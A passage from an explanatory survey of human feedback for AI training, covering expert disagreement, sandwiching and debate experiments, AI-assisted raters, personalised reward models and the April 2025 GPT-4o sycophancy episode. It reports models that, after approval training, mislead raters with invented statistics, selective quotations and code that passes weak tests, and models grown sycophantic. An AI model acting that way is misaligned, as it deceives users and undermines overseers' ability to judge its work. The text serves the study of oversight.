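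They can also agree on which answer is better without agreeing on what is wrong with the other one. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, three evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level compared physicians' answers with a chatbot's. Each preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of 70 cases. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%, and they often disagreed about which answers contained them. The beginner's preferences were as useful as the expert's for choosing between these answers, but they might be less useful for comparing two chatbots that write equally well, where a factual error could be the only important difference.

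### Whether experts share a preference

Replacing crowd workers with experts gives a developer a single target only if the experts agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether three psychiatrists did. The psychiatrists rated 360 answers by four language models to invented messages about mental health, using a detailed rubric with eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm. They first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

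Their agreement was still poor. Jafari and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than differences between raters or chance. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors, and values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. The raters disagreed most on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicide or self-harm, and least on answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

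Even modest disagreements among the psychiatrists could produce these low figures if most of the answers were of similar quality, because the disagreements would then account for most of the variation in the ratings. On answers about suicide, the ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but fairly small.

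The experts disagreed most clearly on whether an answer made the AI's limits plain. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of the answers a 2 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that the answer came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. The average of 3 would represent neither view, and more practice with the rubric would bring their scores together only if one of them gave up a considered position.

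Asking for comparisons would remove some of this disagreement. If one psychiatrist scores two answers 4 and 3, and a stricter colleague scores them 2 and 1, both prefer the first. But the experts would still have different priorities. In interviews, Expert A said that avoiding harm came first. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and never seek help. Expert C put the most weight on the user's culture and circumstances. A and B could well make opposite choices between a cautious, impersonal answer and a warmer but slightly riskier one.

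Three psychiatrists who trained in the United States can't represent their profession, and Jafari and colleagues present the result only as proof that such disagreement can occur. Each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so we don't know whether they would have given the same ratings a second time. The paper also describes 5 on its harm scale as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another, so it is unclear whether Expert C, who gave the highest harm scores, thought the answers especially dangerous or especially safe.

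If experts differ, a developer might model each one separately, starting from the criteria they say they use. Lin, Hirota and colleagues tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) with nine experts in language technology and IT, who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The team edited a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce each expert's scores. When the edits drew on the expert's professional background, the model exactly matched 20% to 39% of the scores, depending on the expert. Adding the expert's written criteria lowered the match rate for seven of the nine, raised it for one and made no difference for the other. The largest drop was from 32% to 18%.

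Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been justifying their scores in hindsight. The model or the editing method may also have made poor use of what they wrote. For one expert, ordinary training on past scores matched 46% of the new ones, compared with 20% for editing, so the scores had a pattern that editing missed. Ye and Benton found that written reviews were very useful for training a judge, but those reviews discussed particular pieces of work, and a language model stood in for the expert.

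Success also varied by criterion. The edited model matched about a third of the scores for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4 to 10% for innovativeness, competitive advantage and whether customers needed the product. Lin and colleagues think the first three are easier to judge from the proposal alone. That makes sense for specificity, but estimating market size surely requires outside knowledge too.

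The experts were not entirely consistent over time either. When they rescored some proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. This is weak evidence of how much experts change their minds, because the paper doesn't give the number of scores, and 37.5% could mean as few as three out of eight.

### When experts depart from a formula together

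Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, found much more agreement among researchers trained in materials science or condensed-matter physics. The team was looking for crystals with flat bands, in which the electrons' energy hardly changes with their momentum. Such crystals can have unusual magnetic or superconducting properties. Researchers can score flatness with a formula that measures how much a band's energy varies. The formula counts only bands that stay close to a particular energy, the Fermi level, over at least half of the plotted path.

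Ten researchers compared the same 200 pairs of crystals by looking at plots of their bands. In pairs where both the majority and the formula favoured one crystal, they favoured the same one 83% of the time. The disagreements may have been careless mistakes, or the experts may have used a criterion that the formula leaves out.

To tell these apart, the team looked at how often the experts disagreed with one another. Each comparison has two options, so two experts disagree exactly when one departs from the formula's choice and the other does not. If they depart from it on shares e₁ and e₂ of the items, and do so independently, then

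expected disagreement = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

If two experts each depart from the formula on 20% of items, and their departures are independent, they should disagree on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of items. They would disagree on 0% if they always departed on the same items, and on 40% if they never departed on the same items. A figure below 32% means that their departures overlap more than chance would predict, which suggests a shared criterion. In the study, 44 of the 45 pairs of experts disagreed less often than independent departures would predict.

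Shared difficulty can produce the same pattern. Suppose every expert gets the easy half of the items right and makes independent mistakes on 40% of the hard half. Each expert still departs from the formula on 20% of all items. Two experts then disagree on none of the easy items and on 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the hard ones, or 24% overall. That is well below the 32% expected if independent mistakes were equally likely on every item, even though the experts share only a difficulty with the same items.

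To address this, Okabe and colleagues grouped comparisons by the difference between the two crystals' scores and calculated the expected disagreement within each group. Actual disagreement was still at least 7.5 percentage points lower than expected. They then simulated experts who found the same items difficult but had no shared criterion. Across 400 simulations, the gap averaged 3.6 points and never reached 7.5. The count of 44 pairs out of 45 is weaker evidence, because it occurred in 4 to 9% of the simulations.

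The experts therefore seem to have shared something that the formula missed, but the test can't show that they were right, because people who all misread a plot in the same way would also pass. A reward model trained on the experts' choices provides some evidence that they were right. It gave a high rating to KCo₂As₂, a known compound that the formula rejects, and other researchers had already attributed that compound's unusual magnetic behaviour to a flat band. The new crystals that the reward model helped to find still need laboratory tests.

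The shared criterion may also come partly from the instructions. For the larger set of comparisons used in training, the guidance defined a flatter band as a wider flat region, ideally isolated from other bands, and the formula does not measure isolation. When the team gave GPT-5.4 the plots and guidance from the 200-pair test, the model agreed with the experts' majority on 25 of the 27 comparisons where that majority differed from the formula. Any careful reader of the plots may therefore have been able to see much of what the experts agreed on.

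The researchers had an easier task than the psychiatrists because they were looking for one visible feature. The psychiatrists had to imagine how an answer would affect a stranger over months or years, and Expert B said there is no objective test for a good response.

### One target or several

Experts' judgements are a usable target when the experts agree more than shared difficulty would explain, give the same answers when asked again, and can be checked against some outside source. Questions of fact often meet these conditions. Pharmacists should agree that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, and if one of them missed it, a reference book would show the mistake. A developer can then treat the pharmacists' judgement as the target and count an untrained rater's preference for the friendly answer as an error.

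Pharmacists may still differ on how firmly to tell the man to ring his doctor, or on how much detail would frighten him. If those differences come from different standards, averaging more pharmacists' scores would only give a more precise estimate of the compromise between them. The developer should then report how many experts hold each view and which view the system follows.

The same panel can provide a single target for one quality and several for another, so Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on each quality before combining scores. They also suggest asking experts to state their approach in advance, publishing the ratings separately for each approach, and sending the most contested answers to a person for review. A crisis line could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers, but the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know who will be asking.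 The results from the nine experts suggest also checking that experts who describe their approach the same way give similar ratings.

Once a developer has collected ratings, reporting all of them takes little extra work. If three psychiatrists rate an answer about suicide 4, 4 and 2, the average of 3.3 suggests that all three mildly approved. The individual scores show that one psychiatrist would have objected to sending it.

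## Checking raters against known answers

Researchers can count how often raters approve wrong answers by using questions with known answers, such as exam questions or programming problems with a full set of tests. They can then find out whether training the model or giving raters an assistant changes that number. These questions leave less room for dispute than cases where, for example, a rater and a pharmacist prefer different answers and people can still argue about which of them to follow.

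### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching. It uses a task on which a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything they have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts judge the result.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) illustrates the idea with medical advice about ibuprofen. People without medical training would have to get sound advice from the model without asking a pharmacist or opening a reference book. They might ask the question in several ways and distrust any answer that changed. A pharmacist would then grade the advice they had accepted.

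Ordinary preference training accepts the raters' approval as final, but sandwiching treats it as a prediction that experts would approve too, and tests that prediction. The comparisons in the previous section measured the gap between raters' and experts' judgements, whereas sandwiching tests whether some way of questioning the model can close it. A method that reliably closed the gap might also work on models that know more than any expert, when nobody could check the result.

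Experts' time is expensive, so most experiments use an answer key instead. This limits the experiments to tasks with a right answer. It also means they don't show how well an expert would have done with the same model, which would be a useful comparison.

Some researchers replace the non-expert too, with a weaker language model, which cuts an experiment from weeks to hours. The weaker model has less knowledge than the stronger one, but it may have been trained on much the same text and share some of its mistakes. Unlike a person, it also doesn't get tired or bored. If the stronger model has no incentive to mislead, the weaker one can do well by accepting every answer, which involves no oversight. Researchers often deal with this by instructing the stronger model to argue for a wrong answer some of the time.

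### Oversight or deference

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind, using a 52-billion-parameter chatbot that Anthropic had trained on preferences. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. Every question had four options, and participants could question the chatbot however they liked.

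| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model beat both the model alone and people alone, which was an encouraging result in 2022. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person on each task who had beaten the model unaided. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, so people could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, but someone overseeing a model on an open question wouldn't have that help.

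The participants were also too confident. On 84 of the exam questions, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for the gains on exam questions. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. If the gains had come from cross-examining the model, longer conversations might have led to more correct answers. But people ask more about hard questions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

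A rough calculation shows that deference could be enough. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will get 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 57% right, which is what people scored alone. If the same person accepts the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right 57% of the time, the score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75%

This is the score that Bowman and colleagues found for people using the model. The calculation assumes that the model does as well on questions the person doesn't know as on the others, which is generous, since some questions are hard for everyone. But the strategy requires no skill at spotting the model's mistakes. People who follow it catch an error only when they could have answered the question themselves, so it protects them less as models take on harder problems.

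Deference doesn't explain the results on the story questions as easily, because nobody knew the stories in advance. Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its success on these questions. Participants could check the model by asking it for a quotation and searching the text for it.

Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment to see whether people could do better than simply accepting a model's answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered four questions with two options each. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for both options. Those who did not see the arguments got 69% right, so they would have done better to accept all the model's answers, 75% of which were right. Those who saw the arguments got 73%, which was not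 significantly different from the model's score.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had more time and could check the model's answers. Over several weeks, they answered 48 questions on the same four subjects. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read an answer by GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

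Raters who had the list of suggestions got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Experts later looked at the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert find the error.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Some said they trusted an answer more because they had found nothing to contradict it. That can be reasonable for an individual. Suppose an answer is 75% likely to be right, and 20 minutes of research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no problem should then be 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 79% confident. But a fifth of the people who research a wrong answer should end up with zero confidence in it, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall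 from 75% to 63%. In the experiment it rose, so participants seem to have overestimated how likely they were to find a mistake if there was one.

The research had some value, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The 12 wrong answers may also have been unusually hard to refute. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tried. Still, the result matters for any developer who hopes that more time and a search engine will make raters reliable judges of law or surgery.

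### Whether training makes errors harder to spot

The model in these experiments was fixed. Training a model on people's approval could make it more accurate, or only more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements of a model's answers before and after such training.

Raters judged a model's work on two tasks. In the first, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a story from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. Experienced readers could consult the story and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the second, a small coding model wrote programs, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

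For the story questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Passing these tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one student's verdicts and another's. The students' verdicts correlated less strongly, at 0.49, with whether the programs were actually correct.

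Training barely changed how often the models were right. It did change how people judged them:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
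| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to a different mix of questions. People didn't try less hard, either. The readers used all their time in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

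The raters' explanations suggest what training changed. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model defended one answer throughout, using invented statistics or selective quotations. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

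Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the code. During training, the model was given only about the first tenth of each story. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered with certainty. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward a correct answer only when that answer also sounded more plausible.

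In these conditions, a model can only guess an answer and argue well for it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original version.

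When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the older model or the lack of reasoning must have contributed to the original result, although elsewhere they attribute it entirely to the missing text. They reran only the version with general preferences. On the programming task, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs. The limit might have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test this.

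Wen and colleagues defended leaving out the story, saying it was deliberate because real raters often can't check a long source. That is true of some rating work, and earlier sections showed how training can go wrong when raters see only part of what happened. But the researchers did not mention the missing text in the paper, and few developers would choose to train a model on questions it can't answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training when a model can't work out the correct answer than about ordinary training.

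Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people, so their critique does not overturn the finding that people approved far more of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever caused the models to write them that way. They also accept that, in general, optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Nobody has measured how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors are, and an accurate model could still be misleading when it is wrong. Suppose people approved 47% of its wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original experiment. The share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from 0.51 × 0.47 = 24% to 0.28 × 0.70 = 20%. Raters would approve slightly fewer wrong answers overall, even though they had become much worse at spotting one. A developer needs to know both the share of wrong answers that raters approve and the share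 of all answers that are wrong and approved, and can't get either from the approval rate.

### Giving raters an AI assistant

An AI system could help people find errors they would otherwise miss for lack of time or knowledge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The team built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time. Without its help, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

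The fact-checker did worse than people when its confidence was low. The team sampled it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The gain over the fact-checker alone is small because people decided only 15% of the cases. It may also be slightly overstated, since the team chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same data.

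Next, the team varied how much of the fact-checker's work people saw on these uncertain sentences. Showing only the search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. People improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did no worse when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but made people significantly worse when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Giving people two opposing reports made no difference whether the verdict was right or wrong, and they may have ignored the reports.

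Collecting more ratings with the quotations shown raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, raters working alone were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made accuracy worse. A developer who tests an assistant only once, on new raters, could easily keep using it after it has stopped helping.

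Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for the same benefits across a wider range of tasks, including spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and detecting deception. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items with known answers, and took the most common answer among three raters. People working alone were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78%.

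The team tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. People's overall accuracy was 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's, little changed from their accuracy without help. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong.

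Overall accuracy hides this because the models were right more often than not. With Sonnet's suggestions, people gained 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right and lost 16.1 points on the other 34.7%:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points

With Gemini's help, the same calculation gives +2 points, which a developer who looked only at the average would have called a success. The items the model gets wrong matter most for oversight, because a rater who agrees with the model adds nothing. People also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans by AI agents with assistance (81% or 85%, depending on the method) than without it (90%).

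Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters picking from it chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test about values. They did not know which answer Sonnet favoured, so something about the wrong answers must have been more convincing. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison between assisted and unassisted conditions was not controlled. They also tried 260 ways of choosing automatically between the person's answer and the model's. Even with the best rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two was more accurate.

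### Critics, debates and model judges

People might rely on an assistant less if another system argued against it. In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Consultancy is closer to ordinary rating, where a person reads one system's case for its own answer.

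Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. The team recruited roughly equal numbers of people whose general beliefs about a topic were true and people whose beliefs were false. Among people who read a debate, the share who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and it finished only a little above what guessing would give. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised the figure to 65.3%.

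The team ran the same debates with language models as judges, which tests whether a weaker model is a fair substitute for a non-expert. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Most other models showed no clear change. Unlike the people, these models could already answer many of the questions, so the team also instructed models to start from true or false beliefs. Debate then hardly changed Sonnet 4's accuracy overall, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly. A model instructed to believe something false may stick to it because it is following instructions, so this isn't quite the same as a person with a mistaken belief. Still, testing debate only on Sonnet 4 would have led to the wrong conclusion that debate doesn't help people.

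Experiments that use a model as the judge can still show how assistance works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. Another copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving wrong solutions is particularly harmful in training because it rewards the model for flawed work.

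In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. When the critic did help, it gave the judge something specific to verify, such as an input that made a program fail. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the pattern would hold for work that no program can check.

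The studies of people fit this explanation fairly well. Quotations from websites, which can be checked in a few seconds, helped inexperienced fact-checkers, while verdicts misled people and gave them little to check. GPT-4's research questions were also meant to encourage checking, but they took a long time to follow up, and people who don't know contract law may not recognise the answer when they find it.

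### Preferences without an answer key

These experiments measure whether people can recognise a correct answer, but developers use raters mainly for questions that have no correct answer. Sophie Bridgers, who co-led the DeepMind study, explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that the team chose fact-checking partly because truth is more objective than preference or quality.

Developers can still use raters' results on factual questions to assess preferences that depend on facts. The man with the sore back may prefer the friendly answer only because he believes it is safe. If raters regularly approve convincing medical errors, their preference for one medical answer over another is poor evidence of what they would choose if they understood the risk. A developer learns less when raters do well, because a rater who spots every drug interaction may still have unusual views about how blunt a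 warning should be.

Breaking a question into smaller ones doesn't always produce parts with known answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research on whether an AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its developers. One smaller question is how much weight to give a particular experiment, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question. Breaking the question up is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open whether they are in this kind of research.

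Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than any AI system on questions of human preference. In an online exchange with Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, a commenter named Charlie objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. Bridgers conceded that "accuracy" might be the wrong word for the claim, which was that people are the source of information about human values, even when that information is hard to elicit. Hurried or badly informed raters can be wrong about what they value, but an action that nobody would endorse under the best conditions can't be in line with human values.

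In QuALITY, the "correct" answers are the ones that several readers chose when they had as much time as they wanted, so tests of hurried readers compare quick human judgements with careful ones. Researchers could do the same for preferences by asking one group to choose between two answers in the usual minute or two, and a similar group to choose after they have had time to read, consult a pharmacist and discuss the choice. If the two groups differed, the quick ratings would be a poor guide to what people want on reflection.

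Charlie's objection applies to the careful group too, because what people conclude on reflection can depend on what they have read and how the arguments were framed. Charlie would rather have AI systems learn an account of human values that allows for such inconsistency, and thinks that a system good enough at predicting a committee's judgements might not need to convene it. Bridgers replied that developers would still need people to check whether the predictions were right. Researchers could measure the problem by giving several groups different reading and advisers. They could then use the conclusions that all the groups reached as an answer key, though no single answer would represent every group on the questions where they disagreed.

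## What users' approval shows after training and release

Hired raters have to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted. Users ask their own questions and are affected by the answers, so their approval should be better evidence of what users prefer. Developers measure it when they test a newly trained model and again after release, using ratings and data on how people use the product. But users usually react within seconds or minutes of reading an answer, before they find out whether it was good.

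### Asking the same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on people's ratings produces a model that the same people prefer. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and the scores that 1,500 people gave to chatbots' answers in 2023 for the PRISM dataset. They trained a pooled version on everyone's scores. A personalised version used the same scores but also learned a short numerical code for each person. A prompted version received a written description of the person instead of extra training. The generic version was the model as Meta released it.

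In September 2025, 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, returned to compare the four models. Each person completed four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed a prompt, saw each model's answer without knowing which model wrote it, and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, scored them out of 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

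| Model | First choice after one answer | Score, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

If participants had chosen at random, they would have picked each model 25% of the time. Two years after giving their ratings, they picked each of the two trained models more often than that on new prompts. The trained models' lead was no smaller for emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not set as a conversation topic. This is good evidence that training moved the model towards what these people choose. Over the same period, the share of the group using language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that the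 description they wrote in 2023 of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

Individual data added little. The personalised model's lead over the pooled one was 1.5 points out of 100, or ten cents a week. Its lead in first choices was of borderline statistical significance, and the final rankings did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues likewise found that personal information in the original PRISM data barely improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised, since people who return to the same topics get answers shaped by the ratings on those topics.

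Much of the trained models' advantage may have come from length. Their first answers were 49 characters (about eight words) longer than the generic model's. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that people chose an answer by about 1.57, so 49 characters would multiply them by 1.57^0.49 = 1.25. The actual odds, relative to the generic model, were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one. The prompted model's answers were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which would give odds of 0.82, and the actual odds were 0.80. On this rough calculation, length could explain nearly all of the prompted model's deficit and most of the pooled model's lead. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead on every measure, while the pooled model's lead shrank more.

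The training also changed how the models behaved. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a companion rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. With length and the other traits held constant, people's ratings out of 100 were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 higher for sycophancy and 1.1 higher for relationship-seeking.

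Multiplying the change in each trait by its reward gives a rough idea of what people were responding to:

- Specificity: 0.46 × 4.9 = 2.2 points
- Sycophancy: 0.50 × 2.3 = 1.1 points
- Relationship-seeking: 0.63 × 1.1 = 0.7 points

The trained models led the other two by about 7 points on average, so roughly a quarter of their lead was associated with flattery and friendliness. But the largest share was associated with more specific answers, which most people would presumably still want on reflection. These are correlations, and a language model did the scoring.

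Nobody asked the participants whether they wanted a model that agreed with them more. Some may have liked the agreement and would defend that choice, while others may have picked the more agreeable answer without noticing why. The participants said they would rather have a model learn from their explicit ratings than from data such as their chat history or psychological profile, but someone can accept the method and still dislike the traits it produces. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't measure long-term effects.

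Approval also depended on how it was measured. The model that a person scored highest was also the one they ranked first in 69% of rounds. People's stated favourites matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first or how much they wrote, only 30 to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. This matters after release, when developers see far more behaviour than stated preferences.

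### The GPT-4o update

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of users' approval misleading a developer. OpenAI says it combines several reward signals in training, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

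A small extra signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 5 points and a flattering one 4, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 2 and 4. If the ratings are added at 0.3 times the weight of the main signal, the honest answer scores higher, 5.6 to 5.2, but at 0.6 times the weight, the flattering answer does, 6.4 to 6.2.

Before release, results generally looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared a small number of users' ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the old version. Some expert testers, who were staff familiar with the company's Model Spec, had misgivings. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although the Model Spec discourages it and staff had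 discussed the risk.

OpenAI followed the users' verdict and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The ratings probably reflected what users liked, and training probably produced more of it, because new users in the A/B test liked the result. But what users liked at the time differed from what OpenAI wanted the model to do. The A/B test could not reveal this difference because it measured much the same kind of approval as the new training signal.

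Users themselves might also have turned against the model after a few more days. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, over that weekend, so a longer trial might have caught the problem without experts. OpenAI published no figures showing whether users changed their minds or whether the wider release reached more people who disliked flattery from the start. It also described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment, and did not report testing it by retraining the model without the thumbs data.

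OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The sycophancy tests are probably the most useful of these changes, because testers often have vague misgivings about a new model, and a company that acted on all of them would hold back many harmless updates. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, partly because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user may give one to an answer that is correct or merely pleasant.

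### What public votes measure

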